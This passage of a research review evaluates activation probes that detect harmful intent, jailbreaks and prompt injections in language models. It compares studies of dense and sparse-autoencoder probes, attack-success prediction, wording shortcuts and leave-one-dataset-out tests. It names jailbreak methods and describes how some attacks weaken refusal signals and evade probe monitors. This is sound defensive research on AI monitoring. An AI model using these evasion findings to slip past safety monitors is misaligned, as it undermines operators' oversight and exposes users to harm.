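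To check that these directions affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues took harmless prompts, added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and pushed the model's activations along each direction. The model answered that the prompt could cause harm when pushed along the harmfulness direction, but still answered "No" when pushed along the refusal direction. They also found that certain jailbreak methods weaken the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal.

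Removing the formatting tokens cut Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96 to 58.9 percent. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model forms its refusal at those tokens. Yeo and colleagues saw a similar drop in other models but attributed it to the unfamiliar input format. However, they also found that refusal-related features are most active on the formatting tokens.

A probe's target may therefore depend on which token it reads, even if the training labels stay the same. The layer may matter too, because *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In some runs, Smith and colleagues read a formatting token, so their probe could have learned refusal. But their training set included jailbreaks labelled harmful, so training would have penalised a refusal probe whenever those jailbreaks worked.

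### A sparse probe that seems to win

Yeo and colleagues report one of the clearest wins for an SAE probe on unseen jailbreaks. Their prompts came from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of plain and adversarial requests, both harmful and harmless. The adversarial harmful requests are phrased to look innocent. WildJailbreak also appears in the 2026 tests that hold out whole datasets.

They trained a dense probe and a sparse probe on equal numbers of plain harmful and plain harmless prompts. They tested both probes on new plain harmful prompts and on adversarial harmful prompts that the model obeyed. The sparse probe was limited to SAE features associated with refusal, 7 on Gemma 2 2B and 10 on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column of the table is one minus the adversarial score, as explained below.

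| Model | Probe | Score on plain prompts | Score on adversarial prompts | Share of adversarial prompts classed as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Dense | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random control | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random control | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

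The dense probe on Llama scored 0.03 because it classed about 97 percent of the adversarial harmful prompts as harmful, while the paper counts "harmless" as the correct answer. The model obeyed these prompts, so a refusal probe should group them with the harmless ones. Yeo and colleagues write that a probe which captured refusal should "detect the adversarial harmful as harmless". A probe that had learned nothing useful should score near 0.5 on this yes-or-no task, whereas reversing this probe's answers would give a score of about 0.97.

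The random control confirms this reading. On Gemma, it scored 0 on plain harmful prompts and 1.0 on adversarial harmful ones. A probe that classes every prompt as harmless would get these scores if the correct label were "harmful" for the plain prompts and "harmless" for the adversarial ones. If the correct label were "harmful" for both, it would score 0 on both.

The ranking reverses when the target is intent. The dense probe catches 97 percent of the successful jailbreaks on Llama and 48 percent on Gemma, while the refusal features catch 34 and 15 percent. An operator who wants to block harmful requests would therefore prefer the dense probe, although the paper describes it as overfitting to the harmful label.

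That doesn't make the dense probe a good detector, because the test set contained no harmless prompts. The false alarm rate therefore can't be measured, and a probe that flagged everything would catch every jailbreak. On Llama, the random control flags almost everything, and its scores of 0.99 and 0.01 are very close to the dense probe's 0.97 and 0.03. The dense probe probably learned to separate plain harmful prompts from plain harmless ones, since it trained on both. But it still needs to be tested on WildJailbreak's adversarial harmless prompts, a control that the DeepMind experiment also seems to have lacked.

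### Why the dense probe did worse on Gemma

Another experiment in the same paper may explain why the dense probe flagged 97 percent of the successful jailbreaks on one model and 48 percent on the other. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite adversarial prompts to make the harm explicit again. They kept the pairs in which the model complied with the original but refused the rewrite, and compared how active the features were on the two prompts.

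| Model | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 10% |

In both models, the adversarial phrasing weakened the refusal features more than the features for harmful content, which stayed almost intact in Llama but were halved in Gemma. If the dense probe mostly detects harmful content, it should keep working on Llama and miss about half the jailbreaks on Gemma, which is roughly what happened. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the harm features weaken because SAE features are sensitive to particular words, and the rephrasing replaces the harmful verbs. The living-room feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found had a similar weakness.

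This is a guess based on two models and a selected set of prompts. If it is right, an intent probe may fail on a new jailbreak style even when refusal is not a factor, because some disguises prevent the model, as well as the reader, from detecting the harm.

### Choosing the refusal features

The sparse probe also started with an advantage, because Yeo and colleagues had already used a lot of labelled data to find its features:

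1. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over harmful instructions and over harmless ones and took the difference. The best of these differences, from layer 15 in Gemma and layer 11 in Llama, became the refusal direction.
2. At every layer, they kept the 10 SAE features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction.
3. They estimated how much each of these features affected the first word of the reply, which is typically "I" in a refusal, and kept the 20 with the largest effect.
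4. They did this separately for seven kinds of harm that the model usually refuses, such as fraud and physical harm, and kept only the features that appeared on all seven lists.

The resulting features respond to concepts such as caution and the need for approval. Features that appeared for only some kinds of harm tended to represent the harmful content itself, and Yeo and colleagues used those as the harm features in the comparison above. Turning down the harm features also weakened the refusal features by about half in both models, so the models seem to detect harm first and refuse partly as a result.

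Each step adds supervision. The refusal direction comes from prompts labelled harmful or harmless, the third step's estimate uses the model's own refusals, and the final selection uses labels for the kind of harm. The dense probe had only WildJailbreak's labels for plain prompts. Intent and refusal go together on those prompts, so training did not favour refusal over intent in the dense probe, while the sparse probe had little besides refusal to use.

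A fairer comparison would give raw activations the same help. The simplest version, which needs no SAE, would project each activation onto the refusal direction from the first step and use that single number as the probe's input. Another would train a dense probe on whether the model refused each prompt. Yeo and colleagues tested neither, so their result shows the value of aiming a probe at refusal, but the SAE's contribution is unknown.

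The SAEs may have reduced accuracy somewhat. They came from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, which were trained on activations from the models before chat training. When Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned some of the Gemma SAEs on chat data, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its SAE reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. Smith and colleagues had found that chat data improved their SAE probes, although a gap remained.

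A refusal probe can't replace an intent probe as a filter, because it groups successful jailbreaks with harmless prompts and mostly flags requests that the model would refuse anyway. But the two could be used together, since a prompt with a high intent score and a low refusal score may well be a jailbreak that is about to succeed. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken only the refusal signal, which suggests that such prompts exist. Yeo and colleagues did not try combining the two probes.

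### Predicting which attacks succeed

Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes directly on attack success. They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. The methods included personas, invented dialogues placed before the request, altered spelling, imitations of encyclopedia articles and optimised suffixes. A judge model decided whether each reply fulfilled the request, counting replies with warnings attached as successes and vague or incoherent replies as failures.

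The first version of the paper covered only Gemma 7B. The version published in 2025 covers five chat models and compares a linear probe with two non-linear ones, a small neural network and a small transformer. All three probes use the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. When the test attacks came from the same methods as the training attacks, the probes' accuracy was above 80 percent on two Llama models and Mistral's Ministral 8B, and at least 70 percent on Gemma and Qwen, compared with 50 percent for chance.

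Then they took the ten most successful attacks on each model and held out one at a time. Averaged over the held-out attacks, the linear probe's accuracy was 41 percent on Qwen, 47 percent on Gemma, and 62 and 64 percent on the two Llama models. On some individual attacks, it was far below 50 percent. Average accuracy was highest on the Mistral model, at 79 percent. That model had no dedicated safety training, so attacks on it may have fewer defenses to overcome, and their success may depend more on the request than on the method.

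Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different, non-linear features of the prompt. Their transfer test supports the claim that the features differ better than the claim that they are non-linear. On models other than the Mistral model, the non-linear probes averaged between 48 and 62 percent on held-out attacks, no better overall than the linear probes. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there might be a universal feature that none of their probes could detect.

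The probes may also have taken a shortcut by recognising the attack method. In the 2024 version, the activations clustered by method, and the invented dialogues succeeded 83 percent of the time, against a median success rate of 4 percent. A probe that only recognised the method could therefore predict success well on familiar attacks but not on new ones. Luo and colleagues measured how well such a shortcut predicts success on their own set of jailbreaks. The best baseline that used each method's success rate reached an AUROC of about 0.77, which was 0.156 below a probe's 0.930.

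Accuracy is also an awkward measure for this test. Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures in the 2024 test sets. The later version lists 300 attempts for nearly every held-out attack, as many as there are requests, so it probably kept the natural proportions. On Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest attack succeeded 14 percent of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right at least 86 percent of the time on any of the attacks. Low accuracy could come from a threshold set on balanced training data, even if the probe ranked the attempts reasonably well. AUROC would have distinguished a poorly placed threshold from poor ranking.

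These findings are consistent with the DeepMind result. Every prompt in Kirch and colleagues' dataset was harmful, so a perfect intent detector would give them all the same high score and could not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A linear probe can therefore transfer well when detecting harmful intent but poorly when predicting attack success. Kirch and colleagues did not test an SAE probe, so their results don't show whether SAE features would have transferred better.

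### What an intent score predicts about success

Luo and colleagues tested whether an intent score catches the most dangerous attacks first. They used Llama 3.1 8B with 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, each in a plain version and a version disguised by one of five kinds of jailbreak template. They trained the score to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. It uses the model's attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones, so it is neither a linear probe on the residual stream nor an SAE probe.

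With the disguise, the model fulfilled 27 percent of harmful requests, up from 5 percent, while the score's AUROC for intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Luo and colleagues then compared the 27 disguised harmful requests that succeeded with the 73 that failed. The score's AUROC for success was 0.220, far below chance, so successful attacks tended to have lower harmfulness scores than failed ones. They found the same reversal on other target models and with a second judge.

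The reversal makes sense if a model refuses partly because it detects harm, since it would then be most likely to answer the requests in which it detects the least harm. The templates did not cause the effect, because the few plain requests that succeeded also had low scores.

With the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, the filter blocked 42.5 percent of the failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8 percent). That is better than no filter, but most of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway.

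Training on attack success instead helped considerably in this experiment. A probe on the same attention features, trained on which attacks had succeeded, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the disguised harmful requests, and 0.875 when Luo and colleagues held out one kind of template. The 0.875 looks much better than Kirch and colleagues' transfer results on the same Llama model, but the test was easier because all five kinds of attack were templates applied to the same requests. Three kinds produced only two successes each, so the 0.875 depends mainly on the other two kinds. On WildJailbreak the AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that only counts words. Luo and colleagues do not claim that their probe transfers between very different types of attack.

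Success labels are also harder to reuse than intent labels. In the 2025 version of Kirch and colleagues' study, a persona attack worked more than 90 percent of the time on the Mistral model, while no attack worked more than 40 percent of the time on either Llama model. A developer who trains a probe on success labels has to run the attacks again for each new model, and probably after each round of safety training. Intent labels stay the same when the model changes, although the probe still needs retraining on the new model's activations.

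## Probes that respond to wording, September 2025 to August 2026

Even with correct intent labels, a probe can learn to rely on the wording of its training prompts instead of their intent. From September 2025, several papers argued that this explains many of the near-perfect scores of linear probes.

### Plain requests from new sources

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each probe was a support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier like the one in the invented question-mark example, and used the last token's activations at the last layer. Accuracy was always above 98 percent when the test prompts came from the same two collections as the training prompts, one harmful and one harmless.

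For the out-of-distribution test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes flagged between 0 and 30.5 percent of the requests in HarmBench, and between 0.4 and 43.4 percent of those in AdvBench. These are plain harmful requests, so the probes failed even without a jailbreak.

Wang and colleagues do not report AUROC for this test, so a badly placed threshold could explain part of the drop. But lowering the threshold to catch more of HarmBench would also have caused more false alarms on Dolly, another collection of harmless instructions. On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions already flagged 5.4 percent of Dolly, compared with 0.5 percent of HarmBench. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench.

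The choice of harmful training set mattered a lot. On all seven models, the probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged more of HarmBench than the one trained on ForbiddenQuestions. A likely reason is the shortcut that Smith and colleagues found in their data, but in reverse. HarmBench's requests are instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, contains questions. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca could learn to classify questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, and it would then miss nearly all of HarmBench. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

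Data preparation may explain why this result differs from that of the DeepMind experiment, where a linear probe kept an AUROC of about 0.999 on new sources. Smith and colleagues had cleaned their data and added hard negatives, whereas Wang and colleagues combined public collections without doing either. The choice of layer is a less likely cause, because Wang and colleagues also tried middle layers on three models, and those probes flagged only 32 to 46 percent of AdvBench. Chat training made little difference either. Wang and colleagues report slightly better transfer for chat models than for their base versions, but their table shows this for only one of three pairs.

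Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models correctly classified at least 96.5 percent of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and almost every harmless prompt, so they can evidently identify harm in these requests when asked. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but their evidence supports this only for probes trained on uncurated pairs of datasets.

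### How far word counts get

Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same collections to test how well wording alone distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Naive Bayes counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in the harmful and the harmless training prompts, and it does not use a language model's activations. Its accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was above 0.95 for most pairs of collections.

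A near-perfect score on such data therefore doesn't show whether a probe detects intent or responds to wording, because either kind of classifier could get easy prompts right. Wang and colleagues report naive Bayes scores only for sources it was trained on. Training it on ForbiddenQuestions and testing it on HarmBench would have been more informative, because if it and the probe made similar mistakes on the same prompts, that would suggest a common cause.

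*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found the same weakness in other datasets. A classifier using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that appear in few texts, reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on detecting toxicity and jailbreaks. On classifying sentiment as positive or negative, it scored 0.83, against 0.97 for the paper's activation-based method. Sentiment depends more on how words combine, as in "not bad". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports that a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than an attention probe on its evaluation datasets. Activations can therefore contain much information that word counts miss, but many tests of harm detection are too easy to show this.

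*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a linear direction with a mean AUROC of 0.98 across 12 models, including some altered so that they no longer refuse. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it caught 80 percent of harmful prompts. The result on altered models makes it less likely that the direction is merely a refusal signal. But the AUROC alone doesn't show whether the direction tracks intent or wording, because classifiers based on word counts also do well on some of these tasks.

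### Harmless sentences in a harmful format

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. In one example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and a collection of harmless ones, then tested them on the rewritten prompts, whose correct label is "harmless".

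Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning. The table shows results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set. The last two columns show false alarms.

| Model | Harmful source | Accuracy on original data (%) | Cleaned prompts flagged (%) | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
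| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 73.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 63.5 | 0.0 |

Across all the training sets tested, the probes flagged between 63 and 92 percent of the cleaned prompts. Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network barely helped on Gemma 3 4B. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process.

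These probes clearly rely on format, but the test can't show that they rely on it alone, because it measures only accuracy at a single threshold. In the invented example, the probe that scores s − q gives a harmful instruction +1 and a harmless one +0.1. It flags both, although its score falls steeply when the harm is removed. Wang and colleagues could have checked for this by comparing each original prompt's score with that of its cleaned version. If the original nearly always scored higher, the probe would be detecting harm but giving format too much weight, which better training data could correct.

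In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the cleaned prompts lie close to the harmful originals. This is weak evidence that the activations don't separate the two groups, because such plots show the directions in which activations vary most. A direction with less variation could still represent harm and separate the groups.

The paraphrasing result is also inconclusive. The HarmBench results suggest that probes trained on a narrow set of harmful prompts may let through almost anything phrased differently. If so, the probes classified the paraphrased prompts correctly only because the wording was unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would settle this and would also be a simple test on an unseen style, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

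Some of the cleaned prompts are also odd and may make little sense, because GPT-4o was told to use substitutes that sound or look like the original words. Its instructions gave "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money". These prompts resemble the ordinary requests in Alpaca even less than they resemble the harmful originals. Asking the language models to classify the cleaned prompts would have been a useful check, but the direct-question test covered only the original collections.

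Wang and colleagues published the paper in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, with the same central claims.

### An AUROC below 0.10

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper listed at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports a more severe failure. Removing the words that best predict the label lowers AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models. The paper concludes that linear probes work largely as sophisticated keyword counters.

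An AUROC of 0.10 means the probe still separates the two groups, but in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would give a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.90. If the probe had only lost the signal it relied on, its AUROC would be near 0.5.

Very small score differences can produce such a reversal. In an invented example, a probe adds 10 points for an alarming word and up to 1 point for technical language. The harmful prompts all contain the word and get 0.2 for technical language, so they score 10.2. The benign prompts lack the word and score 0.4 for technical language alone. The AUROC is 1.0. After someone deletes the alarming word, the harmful prompts score 0.2 and the benign ones still score 0.4. The AUROC falls to 0 even though the gap is only 0.2 points, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An AUROC below 0.10 could therefore come from a weak leftover pattern that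 the alarming words used to outweigh.

The labels are also a problem. Deleting the word "bomb" from a request for bomb-making instructions may leave a harmless request, which an ideal intent detector should score low. Computing an AUROC requires some prompts labelled malicious, so the stripped prompts in *The Illusion of Intent* presumably kept their original labels. If the harm disappeared along with the words, much of the drop from 1.0 to 0.5 would be correct behaviour. The further drop from 0.5 to below 0.10 is harder to explain this way, since harmless stripped prompts should rank level with the benign ones, not below them.

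After a similar edit removed the harmful content, Wang and colleagues instead relabelled the prompts as harmless, and they counted it as a failure that the probes still flagged most of them. A probe that counted alarming words would have passed this test. Wang's probes therefore seem to have learned mostly format, while those in the other paper learned mostly vocabulary, as we would expect if the shortcut depends on the training data.

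Separating wording from intent requires prompts that stay harmful without alarming words. Rewriting a request in ordinary words is better than deleting words, as long as independent judges confirm that the request is still the same. Deleting the same words from both harmful and harmless prompts would also help, because a probe could not then use the deletion to tell them apart.

*The Illusion of Intent* uses a contrastive test set, in which benign and malicious prompts share vocabulary but differ in intent. An invented example is "How can I stop my boss reading my email?" and "How can I read my boss's email?" A classifier that only counts words would have little to distinguish these prompts, and it would have to give the same score to two prompts with exactly the same words in a different order. The paper reports that standard probes showed further weaknesses on this set. Unlike word deletion,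 this test leaves the malicious intent in place, so these failures are better evidence against the probes than the fall to below 0.10.

### A test with no harmful prompts

The simplest test of whether a probe responds to surface features uses only harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measures how well probes' harm scores separate two collections of such prompts. A probe that detects only harm should separate them about as well as chance, which is 0.5. A result well above 0.5 means the probe also responds to topic, style or some other difference between the collections.

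The researchers tested linear probes at a middle layer and an early layer of Vicuna 7B, an older open chat model. They set each probe's threshold so that it blocked about 1 percent of a collection of general instructions.

| Measure | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against benign prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
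| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89% | 21% |
| General instructions blocked | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Benign prompts from the harm benchmark blocked | 26% | 7% |

The early-layer probe separated two kinds of harmless text better than it separated harmful from harmless text. Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer probe detected harm better, and we can place some trust in its score of 0.933 because the benign prompts were written as counterparts to the harmful ones. But it also responded strongly to which collection a harmless prompt came from, with a score of 0.792. In use, this would cause false alarms. A threshold meant to block 1 percent of harmless prompts blocked 26 percent of the benchmark's benign ones.

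The control can detect that a probe responds to wording, but subtracting 0.792 from 0.933 would not measure how much, because the two AUROCs in each column come from different sets of prompts. The control is related to the dataset-identity classifiers in the 2026 tests that hold out whole datasets, but it reuses the harm probe's scores instead of requiring a new classifier.

The middle-layer probe also did badly when the same harmful requests were disguised. An automated search produced 700 disguised prompts aimed at other defences or at the undefended model, and the probe blocked only 30 of them. It blocked none of another 300 aimed at the probe itself. The result on the 700 is closer to a test on an unseen style, because those prompts were not adapted to the probe. On Llama 2 7B, a retrained middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 such prompts, including 100 aimed at it. Most of the attacks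 it blocked would have failed anyway, which fits Luo and colleagues' finding that harm scores detect weak attacks more easily.

The early layer's poor results might suggest choosing the layer where surface traits affect a probe least. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) set out to examine this for probes that read the first tokens of the model's reply, using new templates and several layers. Mitra has since found errors in the evaluation code and states that the paper's empirical results are not supported.

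### Alarming words in long conversations

Besides training data, the way a probe pools its token scores can make it depend on single words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes for conversations about chemical and biological weapons. An earlier probe raised false alarms over technical terms even though it had been trained on plenty of harmless text about chemistry and biology. He and colleagues attribute this partly to pooling that gives most of the weight to a few high-scoring tokens.

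Their probe averages the scores of each run of 16 consecutive tokens. It then takes the K highest of these averages and computes

z = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K highest windows,

where z̄ₜ is the average for the window ending at token t, and K is 8 in most experiments. Training also penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations, so that an isolated spike costs more. He and colleagues leave harmful conversations out of this penalty, since the evidence there may occur in several separate places.

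On one set of tests, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.974, and the new method removed 31.2 percent of the remaining error, raising the AUROC to about 0.982. The gain in harmful conversations caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate was larger, at 35.55 percent. The probe may not, however, require evidence from several places. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one token appears in 16 of them, and the 8 highest-scoring windows could all contain the same alarming word. The averaging and the penalty may explain more of the improvement.

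He and colleagues also found that probes on the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts were consistently better than probes on the residual stream, which most comparisons between linear and SAE probes use.

One of their results is evidence against the idea that probes merely detect words. They fine-tuned models to converse in ciphers that replace characters, then applied probes trained on the original models. The AUROC was still about 0.99, whereas a probe that depended on the visible spelling would have failed. But a model that understands a cipher presumably decodes it internally, so the probe could be responding to the decoded keywords. The result therefore doesn't show that probes detect intent.

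### Whether SAE features share the problem

None of these papers tests a probe on SAE features, so their criticism of linear probes is not evidence that SAE features transfer better. Bricken and colleagues' SAE classifier learned the same academic-formatting shortcut as their linear classifier.

There is also reason to expect SAE features in general to respond to wording. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features that seem to detect reasoning because they are more active on reasoning text than on other text. Such a feature may respond only to a word that often occurs in reasoning, such as "wait". Researchers who choose features for a harm probe by mean difference use the same kind of contrast, so they could pick one that responds only to an alarming word. The paper recommends paraphrasing the texts that activate a feature most and checking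 whether the feature stays active. Its experiments concern reasoning, so they do not measure how often harm features would fail this check.

Paraphrasing a sentence can also set an SAE feature to exactly zero, whereas a linear probe's score would change gradually. This can happen in SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples of features that were barely strong enough to be kept on one sentence and were dropped on a paraphrase. One fell from 128th place to 205th when a sentence about someone's favourite colour became one about a "most cherished color". These are borderline features, however, and a sparse harm probe would probably use stronger ones.

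Nobody has reported running a linear probe and a k-sparse SAE probe on Wang and colleagues' cleaned and paraphrased prompts, using the same training data and pooling for both. This comparison would show which probe depends more on format.

### Training data that wording cannot separate

The test results also suggest how to improve the training data. A developer can label cleaned prompts harmless and add them alongside their harmful originals, so that both classes contain the same sentence patterns. The developer can also pair harmful and harmless prompts that share alarming words, and add harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, such as the adversarial harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. Each kind of pair removes only the shortcut based on what its two prompts share, so a developer concerned about sentence patterns, alarming words and jailbreak templates needs all three kinds.

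*The Illusion of Intent* introduces contrastive intent probing, which trains probes on pairs. In a pilot study, this made probes substantially more robust on same-vocabulary pairs. The result is encouraging, but the test pairs were built much like the training pairs, so an unseen jailbreak style would be a harder test.

The pairs can introduce a new shortcut. If people wrote the harmful prompts and GPT-4o wrote all the harmless versions, a probe could learn to recognise GPT-4o's writing, much as Kantamneni and colleagues' punctuation feature detected machine-written text. Having GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts too, without removing the harm, would guard against this.

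A developer can filter existing prompts instead of writing new pairs. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) built a set of harmful prompts this way, starting with 161,430 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. It trained a TF-IDF classifier to separate these from the adversarial harmless prompts, and in each round it kept the half of the harmful prompts that the classifier separated least well. No classifier scored prompts it had trained on, because it could have memorised their labels. After removing near-duplicates, the paper had 15,000 prompts. Three language models then judged whether each request was feasible, which left 13,527.

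A linear probe that did well on such a set could not be relying on word counts of this kind, but it could still use sentence structure or other patterns that TF-IDF misses. The filter also tends to keep mislabelled prompts, because a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful will look like the harmless ones. The 13,527 prompts keep WildJailbreak's labels, which the feasibility check does not verify. People should check the labels of the hardest prompts before using them to train or test a probe.

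## Tests that hold out whole datasets, 2026

Developers of harm detectors often combine many public datasets and set aside a random share of the prompts for testing. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing, so a probe can score higher by recognising the wording and format of its sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity measured how much this inflates the scores. He used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, which trains a probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

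Zenity has an interest in such probes. According to Zenity Labs, the company built a detector from the same components, a logistic regression on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin's main result counts against that design, so the interest is of little concern here.

### Cross-validation and LODO

Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. "Malicious" is broader here than in the earlier experiments because, besides plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, it also includes prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password from the model. Fomin merged two password datasets that share the same instructions, which leaves 17 datasets for LODO.

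The probe reads the residual stream at the token that ends the user's message. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reads layer 31, the last one. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing.

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | LODO AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

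Fomin reports a gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The cross-validation scores are nearly identical, so a developer who saw only those would not know that the probes on the two Qwen models transfer much worse.

Official test sets can overstate how well a probe handles unseen datasets, because they come from the same sources as the training prompts. Six of the datasets have an official test set, and the Llama probe's AUROC on those was 0.997. On the password dataset, its accuracy was 99.5 percent on the official test set but 79.4 percent when the whole dataset was left out of training. On Jayavibhav, a dataset named after its uploader, accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 percent. On SafeGuard, a set of ordinary requests and attacks, it fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent.

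The LODO scores may still be slightly too high. Fomin found that 10.5 percent of the data were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts. Holding out one benign dataset therefore leaves copies of some of its prompts in the training data.

### Why one-class datasets invite shortcuts

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so anything that identifies one of these 11 datasets also predicts the label. If every Enron email in the training data is harmless, a probe can learn that corporate emails are harmless. It will then classify every Enron email in the test set correctly without relying on any sign of an attack, and may miss an attack hidden in another email.

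Suppose a classifier could identify only which dataset a prompt came from, and scored each prompt by that dataset's share of malicious prompts. Given the sizes and labels of Fomin's datasets, its AUROC in ordinary cross-validation would be about 0.97, even though it couldn't detect harm. The real probe's AUROC is only slightly higher, at 0.996. Under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, the hypothetical classifier would have no score to assign to prompts from the held-out dataset.

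Accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt in reasonable numbers, so one-class datasets don't fully explain the drop. A mixed dataset can have its own pattern, such as phrasing that appears only in its attacks.

Adding datasets and changing how probes pool tokens have not closed the gap either. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained five kinds of probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, again with Llama 3.1 8B. Some probes used a single token, while others used averages, maxima or attention over the whole message. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation, while the five kinds scored between 0.81 and 0.92 under LODO. This is not an independent replication, because all three authors work at Zenity.

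Tests that hold out only the attack give much higher scores. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector on four families of attacks that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. For each family, the detector had not trained on that family, yet it caught 99.98 percent of attacks on average, with no false alarms. But the benign test prompts came from the same pool as the benign training prompts, so a detector could do well by learning what that pool looks like and flagging everything else. The perfect scores in *BASIS* came from a similar design, which changed the type of injection but kept the clean data the same.

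### Datasets and jailbreak styles

Holding out a dataset changes the source, format, topics and labelling rules together, which can make LODO harder than a test that changes only the jailbreak style. LODO can also be easier, because the same style may appear in the training datasets. For example, WildJailbreak relies heavily on role play, and so does Qualifire, a mixed collection that stays in the training data when WildJailbreak is the test set.

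Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. Removing both of his dedicated jailbreak datasets at once lowered accuracy on them from 70.8 to 69.8 percent. However, the mixed collections presumably stayed in training, and some of them contain jailbreaks, so the category was probably not fully unseen. Removing both collections of plain harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, lowered accuracy on them from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. These two have especially similar activations, so training on one had improved accuracy on the other.

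The raw-activation probe was still useful on datasets it had not seen. With its threshold set to flag 3.0 percent of benign prompts, the same share as Meta's Llama Guard, it caught 55.6 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 28.9 percent for Llama Guard. On plain harmful requests, the probe caught 63.9 percent and Llama Guard 97.4 percent. At a stricter limit of 0.4 percent of benign prompts flagged, the probe caught 20.4 percent of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard 2, another Meta detector, caught 48.5 percent.

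### Raw activations and SAE features on Llama

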